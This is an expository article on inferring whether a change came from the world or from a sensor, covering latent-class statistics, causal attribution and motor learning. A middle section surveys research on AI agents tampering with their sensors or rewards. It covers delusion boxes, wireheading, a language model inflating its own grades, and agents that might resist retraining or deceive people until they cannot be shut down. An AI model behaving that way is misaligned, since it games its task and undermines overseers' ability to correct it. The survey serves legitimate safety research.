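Two detectors are not enough. Their records supply three independent numbers (how often both fire, only the first and only the second), but there are five unknowns, namely the probability of rain and two error rates for each detector. Three detectors supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. To see how the solution works, let c₁₂ be the covariance of detectors 1 and 2, which is how often they fire together minus how often they would do so if they were unrelated. If their errors are conditionally independent,

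c₁₂ = p(1 − p) d₁ d₂

where d is a detector's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate. The three pairs give three such equations, and c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = p(1 − p)d₁². A similar covariance for all three detectors equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d₁d₂d₃, which makes it possible to solve for p and then for everything else.

In the example, each pair of detectors originally has a covariance of 0.134. If it rains more often, all three covariances rise to 0.16. If detector 1 starts giving more false alarms, its covariances with the other two fall to 0.096, while the covariance of detectors 2 and 3 stays at 0.134.

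The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a general version of this result in 1977. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, used it to show when a hidden class and the error rates of its "views" are identifiable, meaning that only one set of values fits the full distribution of the data. For each view, make a table with one row per hidden class, listing the probability of each possible reading. Let I be the largest number such that any I rows are linearly independent. With r classes, the three views identify everything if

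I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

For rain and no rain, r = 2, so each table needs two independent rows, which means each detector must fire at different rates in wet and dry hours. Allman and colleagues also proved that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no detectors (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up) are enough except in special cases with zero probability. With four kinds of weather, for example, five detectors are enough. The number of classes, r, must be known beforehand.

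One ambiguity always remains because the class labels are arbitrary. A detector that fires in 90% of rainy hours and 10% of dry ones can equally be described, with the names swapped, as firing in 10% of "rainy" hours and 90% of "dry" ones. Assuming that the detectors do better than guessing resolves the ambiguity.

The three views can even come from a single detector. Allman and colleagues' result for hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends only on the one before, implies that three consecutive readings are usually enough for a two-state world and a yes-or-no detector. The readings from the previous hour, the current hour and the next hour serve as three views of the current weather. This doesn't contradict Klymenko's proof, because the assumption about how weather persists supplies the missing information. The result also requires the detector's errors to be unrelated from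 hour to hour. If a wet detector takes several hours to dry, it will give runs of false alarms that look like rain.

Another option is to use two tests in two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes this method, which Hui and Walter introduced for evaluating medical tests when no reliable reference test exists. The disease must be more common in one population, and each test must have the same error rates in both. The results then give six independent numbers for estimating six unknowns, which are the disease's prevalence in each population and the false positive and false negative rates of each test. Treating "before" and "after" as the two populations would assume that the sensors had not changed, which is the question at issue.

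### When detectors share a fault

Shared faults break conditional independence. Suppose detectors 1 and 2 are in the same housing and always agree, even when they are wrong. The three-detector calculation then makes both appear perfect and puts the frequency of rain at 34% of hours, which is their firing rate. Detector 3 is just as good as they are, but appears to have a sensitivity of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. In effect, the calculation treats whatever sets off detectors 1 and 2 as rain. The result fits the data exactly, so no discrepancy reveals the mistake.

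A fourth detector makes it possible to check the model's fit, but the check doesn't reliably identify the problem. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to make the same mistakes in people with the disease. They fitted about half a million data sets with a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. The model usually overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests and underestimated how common the disease was. This makes sense, because the model treats patients whom both tests miss as healthy. The other two tests often flag those patients correctly, and the model counts those results as false alarms.

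A common check looks for pairs of tests that agree either more or less than the fitted model predicts. It flagged the related pair in only 12.1% of cases and the two unrelated tests in 64.9%. It was better at detecting that something was wrong somewhere, which it did in 74.3% of cases.

Sometimes checking how well a model fits the data can't show whether its accuracy estimates are right. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites a result by Albert and Dodd that models with different patterns of dependence can fit the same data equally well but give different accuracies for the tests. Allowing for every possible dependence between pairs of tests doesn't solve this, because it usually introduces too many unknowns. Okkaoglu and colleagues say that the dependences should ideally be chosen using knowledge of how the tests work. For the rain detectors,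 that means finding out whether they share a housing.

### Dividing a change among causal mechanisms

When the weather and the detector have both changed, an operator may want to know how much each contributed. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to its direct effects. The joint distribution then splits into one factor for each variable,

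P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ).

Each factor is a causal mechanism, and the method assumes each can change without altering the others. For the detector, the graph is S → O, and its mechanisms are P(S), which describes the weather, and P(O|S), which describes the detector's behavior.

The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how much the result changes at each step. Suppose that rain has gone from 30% to 40% of hours and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 23.3%. The firing rate rises by 16 percentage points, which the method divides as follows:

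| Order of replacement | Due to weather | Due to detector |
|---|---|---|
| Weather first | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Detector first | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The order matters because false alarms happen only in dry hours, and there are more of those before the rain increases. The averages over all possible orders are called Shapley values, a concept from game theory. They always add up to the total change, and they can be negative. In the earlier example where more rain and lower sensitivity cancelled out, the weather's contribution is +12.8 points and the detector's is −12.8.

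These calculations require P(S) and P(O|S) for both periods. The firing record gives only P(O), so somebody must also know the true weather for at least a sample of hours.

The operator has to correct for the second detector's error rates before using its readings in place of the true weather. Without this correction, the answer can be wrong even if that detector is unchanged. Suppose that only the weather changes, from 30% to 50% rain. The first detector used to fire in 74% of the cases where the second one did, and now fires in 82% of them, because a larger share of the second detector's alarms are now real. The first detector's overall firing rate rises by 16 points, and a calculation that treated the second detector's readings as the true weather would attribute about 6 of those points to a change in the first detector.

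Errors in estimating the mechanisms can also look like changes. Two samples from the same distribution give slightly different estimates, so Budhathoki and colleagues first test whether each mechanism has changed. In their simulations, linear regression, which matched the simulated relationships, estimated each mechanism's contribution almost correctly. Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method, became less accurate as the changes got larger.

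The causal graph must also be correct, and *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) repeats this condition when it restates the method. Engineers sometimes know the graph because they built the system, and *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) applies the same idea to maps of machine-learning software.

### Looking for effects of the true state

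Data that don't include the true state may still include its effects. For example, real rain makes water run through the gutter and a false alarm does not, so an alarm is suspicious if the gutter is dry.

Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, turn this into a general method. Each variable has a true value and a recorded value, and only true values affect other variables. A change in the process can therefore spread to later variables, while a recording error affects only one entry. In New York taxi data, their program found a trip recorded as 9.4 miles that took 0.2 minutes and cost $2.50. The pick-up and drop-off points were almost identical, so the distance was a recording error. The program also found short trips with a fare of $52, the flat rate for JFK airport. Those fares were real, and the totals included them.

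This doesn't help with a variable that has no recorded effects. Suhr and colleagues show that, if unusual true values and recording errors follow the same distribution, even infinite data can't distinguish them at such a variable. The method also assumes that nothing in the system acts on the recorded value. A thermostat violates this assumption because it controls the heating based on its thermometer's reading.

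### Assuming that few mechanisms change at once

Suhr and colleagues' method favors explanations with fewer failures. The general form of this idea is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, under which only some of the causal mechanisms have changed when data from two settings differ.

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) shows that this assumption can reveal which of two variables is the cause. Suppose that the records include the true weather and that rain goes from 30% to 50% of hours. If rain causes alarms, one mechanism, P(rain), has changed and the other, P(alarm | rain), has not. If alarms caused rain, both mechanisms would have changed, P(alarm) from 34% to 50% and P(rain | alarm) from 79% to 90%. The direction with only one change is the right one. The method works equally well if the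 detector changes and the weather doesn't. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also proves that variation in either the cause or the mechanism that links it to the effect is enough to identify the direction.

For more variables, Perry and colleagues compare settings in pairs and count how many mechanisms would have to change under each possible graph. The true graph has the lowest count, and with enough settings that differ in only a few mechanisms, it is very likely to be the only graph with that count. Comparing all the settings at once works less well, since every mechanism may have changed between at least two of them.

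The assumption is less useful for the original one-detector puzzle. It rules out mixtures of more rain and more false alarms, but it can't choose between the two because each needs only one change. If three detectors all start firing more often, more rain requires fewer changes than three separate faults. But a fault in a shared power supply is also a single change, so counting changes can't rule out a common-mode fault.

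Sometimes one event changes both the world and the sensor. Autumn may bring more rain and also more dew, which sets off the detector on dry nights. If rain is now at 40% and false alarms at 23%, someone who assumes that only one of them changed will wrongly conclude that rain is at 50% or that false alarms are at 33%.

Data from many seasons could reveal the connection. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that each variable's mechanism changes independently of the others and differs between fewer than half of all pairs of settings. If two mechanisms keep changing together, a hidden common influence is a likely reason. One wet autumn wouldn't be enough to show this, because two independent changes can coincide by chance.

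### Changes in variables that nobody observes

Sometimes every recorded value is a mixture of several hidden quantities, as when the answers to a personality questionnaire reflect a few underlying traits. Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* that one can find out which hidden mechanisms have changed without first working out the hidden causal graph. They write the data as X = GZ, where the matrix G mixes the hidden variables Z into the observations X. The hidden variables affect one another linearly, and each has its own source of random noise.

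The method needs only two settings. It first separates the noise sources with independent component analysis, a standard technique that works if at most one source is normally distributed. Each source must have a distinct distribution that stays the same in every setting, so that the method can match sources between settings. The method then compares how each source relates to the observations across settings. If that relation is the same up to a change of sign, the corresponding mechanism has not changed.

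The theorem assumes that G is the same in every setting. In O = f(S; θ), G is the observation channel, so the theorem assumes that only the world changes. In Chen and colleagues' example, 50 questions measure five traits in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. If Australians understood some of the questions differently, the method could report that as a difference in personality.

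*Understanding Catastrophic Interference* (2025) relaxes this assumption with a framework for recovering hidden variables that does not require the same mixing function in every setting. Recovering the variables this way still requires other assumptions, and it is a different task from deciding whether the world or the sensor changed.

### Learning by acting

An operator who can intervene could also cover the rain detector for 100 hours. Every alarm would then be false, so about 10 alarms would suggest that the detector is normal and about 33 that it is faulty. The cover sets S to a known value, which removes the uncertainty about the weather. The test works only if the cover doesn't also remove the cause of the false alarms, which it might do by keeping off dew.

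An agent that is still learning what its actions do has to vary them. Suppose a room's temperature above the outside air follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), where u is heating or cooling and a and b are unknown. If the controller always sets u to −0.1x, the data determine only a − 0.1b. A room with a = 0.9 and b = 1 looks the same as one with a = 0.95 and b = 1.5. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) makes the general point that learning how a hidden state responds to actions depends on which actions the agent takes in each state.

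Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, simulated an agent that had to discover from its own movements that there was an outside world. It had one motor, which turned a distance sensor, and the only object was a wall that sometimes moved. The agent did not know what the motor or the sensor did. It turned the sensor at random and recorded which combinations of motor position and sensor reading tended to follow one another.

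The agent can undo any change in its reading by turning back, unless the wall has moved. Its experience therefore divides into groups of states, and its own movements can take it between states within a group but not from one group to another. A clustering program found these groups, which corresponded to the 15 positions of the wall, although some readings were ambiguous because they fitted several positions.

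The method works only if the wall moves less often than the agent does. Otherwise, transitions between groups are about as common as transitions within them, and the groups disappear.

Laflaquière and colleagues tested their agent with a moving wall but not with a faulty sensor. If the sensor developed a constant error, the agent would also be unable to restore the old reading by reversing its movement, and it would probably treat the error as a new position of the wall. When the agent can't undo a change, it can conclude only that its own movement didn't cause the change.

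More specific movements can distinguish between the remaining explanations. For example, a robot faces a long, flat wall 2 metres away, and its distance reading changes from 2 to 3 metres while it is standing still. Turning by 60 degrees should double the distance along the sensor's line of sight, and driving 1 metre straight towards the wall should reduce the distance ahead by 1 metre.

| Explanation | Facing the wall | Turned 60 degrees | Facing it, after driving 1 m closer |
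|---|---|---|---|
| Wall is now 3 m away | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Sensor reads 1 m too high | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Sensor reads 50% too high | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |

The robot can detect the constant error by turning and the proportional error by driving forward. Both tests assume that it moves as commanded. If the wall is 3 metres away but the robot drives 1.5 metres when commanded to drive 1, its readings will be 3, 6 and 1.5, and it will wrongly conclude that its sensor is faulty.

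## What theory says about agents that can alter their own sensors

An agent that can alter its own sensor may already know whether the world or the sensor has changed, because it caused the change. The problem then is its incentive, since a false reading may bring it more reward than a true one.

Suppose a program runs the heating in an office and earns one point for every hour in which the thermometer reads at least 20 degrees. In winter the heater can't always manage that. The program also controls a lamp next to the thermometer which, when on, keeps the reading at 20 or more however cold the room is. In terms of O = f(S; θ), the heater acts on S and the lamp acts on θ. The points depend only on O, so even a perfect method for telling the two kinds of change apart would not stop the program from using the lamp.

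In reward-input tampering, an agent changes the information its reward function receives, beyond the intended range, instead of doing the task. In reward-function tampering, the agent rewrites the program that computes the reward. The older term "wireheading" can mean either, and comes from experiments in which rats used electrodes to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat.

### The delusion box

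Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) introduced the standard thought experiment, in which an agent has a "delusion box". The box sits between the environment and the agent's inputs and can replace any observation with another. At each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and what the box should do. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible, and it receives that reward as part of its observations, so it can set the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.

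Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises the argument with two inequalities. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, for honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), assuming that honest work earns the maximum if there is no box. The box is therefore the better choice when P > 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83, and an agent that finds and tries a box will soon be more certain than that.

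Ring and Orseau made a similar argument about an agent that pursues a goal and judges its success from its observations. The argument also applies to an agent that tries to predict its next observation, since the box can show it the same thing forever. An agent that seeks knowledge does not consistently use the box, presumably because it can already predict what a box under its own control will show. Ring and Orseau also concluded that, under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. With its reward fixed at the maximum, it has little left to do except keep its code intact.

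These arguments are not complete proofs, as Hibbard points out. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple version. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and always produces the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. Each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by a factor γ. Tampering forever is then worth

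1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

One honest action followed by the best possible behavior is worth at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 1 − r_task less than the value of tampering immediately. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, tampering immediately is worth 10, and acting honestly first is worth at most 9.8. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has a similar result for a single action that sets all future rewards to the maximum. Both proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. If tampering stopped working after a while, or left the agent unable to act, honest work could be worth more.

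Africa and Ting also trained two small language models that graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's grades for its summaries rose to about 0.95, while an outside measure of their quality stood at about 0.05. When the outside measure determined the reward, the same model scored about 0.20 on it. The incentive caused only part of the inflation, because the model still overrated its summaries by about 0.55 when its grades did not affect its reward.

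Limiting how much reward an agent can collect does not necessarily help. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents with bounded rewards, modelled on needs that can be satisfied, in a small game called DoorKey. The agents solved the game in 71 of 80 runs when they could not tamper, and in 2 of 80 when they could.

### Drawing the routes to a reward

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

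Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drew such a diagram for an agent that can alter its observation channel. It contains two short routes from an action to a reward:

action → world state → observation → reward

action → θ → observation → reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward by the upper route, but a standard reinforcement-learning agent will use whichever pays more.

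Their illustration is a small grid with one real diamond, which the agent should push into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds were in the goal area when it last looked there. Each visit to a special square adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible positions, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, and the fake moves with the agent's view. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. The agent earns the most by covering all four positions with fakes and then going to look at the goal area.

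An agent also changes what it sees when it turns its head, but its designers expect it to do that. Tampering means changing how the observation relates to the facts that matter for the task. A photograph placed in front of a security camera does this, even though the lens still transmits the light that reaches it.

The diagram shows which quantities can affect which, but not by how much. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's action through θ to a reward, altering θ cannot be a means to more reward, whatever the numbers are. If there is such a chain, tampering may still gain the agent nothing, because the lamp in the office may be too weak to warm the thermometer, or the room may already be warm enough to earn every point. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls a diagram "compatible with" an incentive if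 some choice of probabilities would create it, though the actual probabilities may not.

This makes the diagrams most useful for designs that remove a chain altogether. *MONA* (2025) describes training agents on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval. The diagram then has no route from an action to rewards at later steps, so the agent has no incentive to set up a deception over several steps to gain a later reward. The route to the current reward remains, so the method does not rule out tampering in a single step.

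### Sharing a sensor with the reward function

Altering a sensor puts an agent at a disadvantage if the agent also needs that sensor to act. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 0.8 points an hour by cleaning, and would earn 1 point an hour with a photograph of a clean room taped over its camera. If the robot uses the same camera to find its charger, its battery dies after five hours and it collects only 5 points, whereas cleaning for 100 hours would have earned it 80. But if a separate camera on the ceiling determines the score, the robot can tape the photograph over that one, still find its charger, and collect 100 points in the same 100 hours.

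When the agent and the reward function share an observation, the diagram has an arrow from that observation to the agent's next action, and from there to later rewards, so the agent has a reason to keep the observation informative. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this only partly offsets the incentive to tamper, and that separate observations remove the offset. In their grid, the agent and the reward function share one view, but the agent still benefits from tampering because it needs to see very little once it knows the way to the goal area.

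Adding an independent sensor to catch accidental faults may make deliberate tampering more attractive to an agent if the reward depends on the new sensor and the agent can reach it.

### Basing rewards on the whole history

A reward function that receives only the latest image may be unable to detect a picture taped to the lens, but the full history of actions and observations also records the agent's visit to the special square. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the tampering problem. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action after the same history. The function gives reward only as long as the history matches that policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up and one step to the right, then stops.

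This is useless as a design, because anyone who could write down the policy could install it directly. A practical reward function would have to recognise success achieved by methods that nobody had listed in advance. The condition can also fail. In a random or unfamiliar environment, a reliable policy usually requires observations that carry some information about the task. The remedy does not cover reward-function tampering either, because a reward function can't penalise anything after the agent has replaced it.

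Theorists are also studying what an ideal agent would do with goals other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, to more general utility functions over histories. But *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the original AIXI acts on its environment from outside, so nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A robot's code and sensors are part of its environment, so something in that environment could overwrite its policy.

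### Basing rewards on the agent's beliefs

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its latest observation. He compares this with caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He judges their happiness from his beliefs about them, so he has a reason to avoid illusions that would make those beliefs less accurate.

One of his examples shows how an agent could learn that its observation is different from the world. It amounts to a hidden switch that is set by a coin flip every fourth step and stays where it is in between. A display normally shows the switch's position, but the agent can make it show anything. At each step the agent guesses where the switch will be at the next step, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

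During a training period the agent can experiment. Suppose the display has just changed to "on", and the agent overrides it for two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (hidden) | on | on | on | on |
| Override | none | "off" | "off" | none |
| Display | on | off | off | on |

When the agent stops interfering, the display returns to its old value. Something other than the display must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the switch. If the override had moved the switch, the display would have kept showing "off" until the next coin flip.

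After training, the utility function applies to the switch in the agent's model. If the agent leaves the display alone, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overrides the display, it can't see the switch and averages 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the display alone.

The result depends on tying the utility function to the right variable. If the designers had tied it to the display, the agent could make the display match every guess and score 1. The designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they have to describe the switch in general terms. Hibbard describes it as "the environment variable that is observed" and assumes that this will match the switch, though he accepts that such a description may match nothing in the learned model. He presents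 his argument as two examples, not a general proof. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need its observations, so it would lose this reason to protect them.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add that the agent's beliefs must represent progress on the task. An agent that learns by predicting its observations has a reason to keep track of real diamonds only if they sometimes affect what it sees. They do in the grid, where the lens starts clean and the agent can clean it again. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. If it counts some confused state of the model as "many diamonds", the agent may have an incentive to get into that state.

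### When the agent's model changes

Further training can change how a model stores the same belief. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the switch is on, and its model stores this as (0.9, 0.1) before an update and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. A reward function that gives more reward for a larger first number now encourages the agent to turn the switch off instead of on, although nothing in the world has changed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call such reversals of behavior time-inconsistency and describe two designs that deal with it.

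A "TI-considering" agent takes the reversal into account when it plans. If its model changed, its future self might work against its present aims, so it may have an incentive to prevent such changes, which could include resisting further training.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would use its current model to choose all its future actions. In such a plan, a later change to the model does not affect the rewards, so the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent one. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

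The same two designs apply to changes in the reward function. In another version of the grid, the reward function initially rewards gathering rocks by mistake, and passing a user's square corrects it to reward gathering diamonds. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent does not try to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds, as intended. Designers who worry more about accidental damage to the reward function might still choose an agent that protects it.

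### Corrupted reward channels

False rewards can also mislead an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. In the paper's model, each state s has a true reward R(s), but the agent observes C_s(R(s)), where C_s describes the corruption in that state. C_s is again an observation channel, and the quantity being measured is the true reward.

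If any corruption is possible, the agent can't learn which rewards are real. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. Two explanations fit:

| | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor works | True reward if the sensor inverts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cakes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Whatever the robot does, its true rewards under the two explanations add up to 1 per step, so doing better under one means doing worse under the other. Because of this trade-off, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the worst possible, where regret is the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knew the truth.

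Even when corruption is limited, an agent that tries to maximise true reward can do badly if it has no way to check what it observes. The 2017 paper considers such an agent, which treats its observations only as evidence. Suppose corruption is possible in 100 states, and the agent knows that at most two are corrupt. After exploring, it chooses the state that looks best, which in the worst case is corrupt. It may then stay permanently in a state with a true reward of 0.01 when another state has a true reward of 1.

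The difficulty arises because the agent can observe a state's reward only while in that state. A robot that could also learn about rewards from other states might, while in the kitchen, ask a person whether showering is valuable. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can travel between all the states can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can also learn each reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking a majority vote, as with the thermometers.

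When such checks aren't available, the agent can limit its losses by optimising less aggressively. A "quantilising" agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in whichever state it chooses. The guarantee is much weaker when the agent tampers with its own sensors. An agent with fake diamonds on its lens carries the corruption from state to state, so corrupt states may no longer be rare.

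### Whether advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward. They consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that its goal is to satisfy them, or that its goal is to receive the reward signal. Both conclusions fit every reward it has received. If it produces the signal without satisfying them, it still receives the reward, so nothing it observes can refute the second conclusion.

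The argument holds only if the agent considers the signal as a possible goal and has no strong prior bias against it. The agent must also stand to gain more than it loses by testing that idea. It needs enough freedom of action to interfere with the signal, and Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that simple systems with restricted actions lack this freedom. The argument also assumes that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at any winnable game, so people could not reliably stop it.

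*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even the prospect of tampering would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people. It might behave well until it could prevent anyone from shutting it down. Cohen and colleagues discuss possible remedies, including short-sighted agents, imitation of humans and quantilisation, and explain their concerns about each.

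A common objection is that training with reward does not necessarily produce an agent that seeks reward. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program uses to make actions more or less likely. The trained system may never represent that number or plan to increase it. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises this and other objections with Cohen. One reply is that a "reinforcement-learning agent" is by definition an agent that maximises reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define the term that way, which makes their theorems valid but does not establish whether a particular trained system fits the definition.

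The experiments on self-grading and DoorKey do not resolve this objection, because the agents could tamper during training and receive reward for it. The objection is most relevant to an agent that has never been rewarded for tampering.

If behavior depends on what training rewarded, designers can try to remove the incentive to tamper with sensors during training. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to care for people, considers an agent that can falsify a report or hide an observation. It defines the training measure by the actual state of the person receiving care, and proves how much of the training signal can come from reports without undermining the result. Designers can read a simulated person's state directly, but with real people they must rely on observations.

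## Experiments on how people assign errors to themselves or the world

A robot that tests its distance sensor by moving must know how its movements should change the readings, and animals need the same kind of knowledge. People make about three rapid eye movements a second, and each one sweeps the image of the scene across the retina. As *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect* points out, the retinal image alone cannot show whether the eye or the scene has moved, yet people do not see the world jump.

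### Subtracting the effects of one's own movements

The standard explanation is that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of that command to predict the sensory result. It subtracts this prediction from the actual input and attributes the remainder to the outside world. The copied command is called an "efference copy", and the input that results from the animal's own movement is called "reafference".

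The idea comes from von Holst and Mittelstaedt's *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950), which asked why stimuli caused by an animal's own movements do not set off the reflexes they trigger when the animal is still. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes one of their experiments, in which they turned a fly's head upside down. Once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling.

In a hypothetical example, a normal fly that turns 10 degrees to the right sees its surroundings move 10 degrees to the left, as it predicted, so subtracting the prediction leaves zero. With the fly's head upside down, the same turn makes the surroundings appear to move 10 degrees to the right, and subtracting the prediction leaves 20 degrees of apparent movement to the right. Flies turn to follow moving surroundings, so the fly turns further right, which produces still more apparent movement.

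The fly reacted as if the world were turning, although its surroundings were still and the experimenters had changed only its observation channel. The difference between the sensory input an animal predicts and the input it receives is a residual. As with the residuals that engineers compute, its cause can't be identified from the residual alone. Bodies grow, tire and age, so an animal also needs some way to tell when a residual means that its predictions are out of date.

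### Dividing an error between body and world

If someone throws a stone with their right arm and it lands 10 metres short, the stone may be heavier than they thought, or their arm may be weaker. *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (Berniker and Kording, 2008) uses a throw like this to show that the two explanations call for different corrections. A heavier stone needs a harder throw from either arm, while a weaker right arm needs more effort with every stone but the left arm can throw as before.

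Their model divides an error according to how much each possible cause tends to vary. In the simplest version, the error is e = b + w, where b is the part due to the body and w the part due to the world. If the two vary independently around zero with standard deviations σ_b and σ_w, the best estimate of the body's part is

b = e × σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Berniker and Kording got their best fit to published experiments with σ_w/σ_b = 0.4, which means that people act as if their bodies vary more than the world does. The body's share is then 1/(1 + 0.16), or 86%. The thrower would attribute 8.6 metres of the shortfall to the arm and 1.4 metres to the stone. They would therefore correct for only 1.4 metres when throwing the same stone with the left arm, and for 8.6 metres when throwing a different stone with the right. (The full model estimates 13 properties of the arm and its surroundings at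 once.)

The ratio can differ between arms. People use their non-dominant arm less, so they may be less sure of its properties. If the ratio for that arm is 0.1, the body's share rises to 99%, which leaves almost nothing for the dominant arm to use. This could explain why several experiments found that skills transferred from the dominant arm to the non-dominant arm but not the other way.

Berniker and Kording also compared their model with versions that attribute all errors to the body or all errors to the world. In one experiment they simulated, people learned to reach in a rotating room, where the rotation pushed their arms sideways, and then reached with the other arm after the room had stopped. The model's predictions were off by 3.8 mm on average, compared with 10.0 mm for the world-only version and 16.7 mm for the body-only version. For an experiment with a weight strapped to the forearm,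 the model did only slightly better than the world-only version (16.5 mm against 17.3 mm). Because Berniker and Kording chose the ratio to fit the data, the results show that one number can roughly account for several experiments, but not that the brain does this calculation.

An experiment with two hands tests the role of variability more directly. Participants steered a single cursor with both hands unseen while the experimenters rotated the cursor's path. The non-dominant hand corrected more and learned more. According to *Motor Control*, follow-up experiments showed that this happened because whichever hand had recently made more errors learned more. That fits the formula, although here people were dividing the error between two parts of the body rather than between themselves and the world.

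### Gradual and sudden changes

The speed of a change also affects whether people attribute it to themselves or to the world. Berniker and Kording (2011), in *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances*, added this effect to their model. The new version always updates its estimate of the body, but updates its estimate of the world only when a mismatch is too large for noise and the current estimate of the body to explain.

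They set the noise at 2.5 degrees. If a cursor suddenly veers 30 degrees off course, the mismatch is twelve times the noise, and an external disturbance becomes the likely explanation. If the cursor's path rotates a little at a time, the estimate of the body can adjust along with it, and no large mismatch appears for a long time. In their simulations, the final estimate of the external disturbance was only a little more than half as large after a gradual change as after a sudden one.

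This agrees with experiments in which a robot handle pushed people's hands off course. After a gradual increase in the force rather than a sudden one, people made initial errors about twice as large when they switched to the other hand, so less of what they had learned carried over to that hand. In another experiment, a gradual increase also led to larger aftereffects once people let go of the handle. Aftereffects are errors in the opposite direction, which occur because the person is still correcting for a disturbance that has stopped.

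The opposite inference applies to Klymenko's tank, where a sudden jump in the reading had to come from the sensor because the water level could not rise that fast. A sudden change suggests that the source is whichever can change suddenly, the world or the sensing channel.

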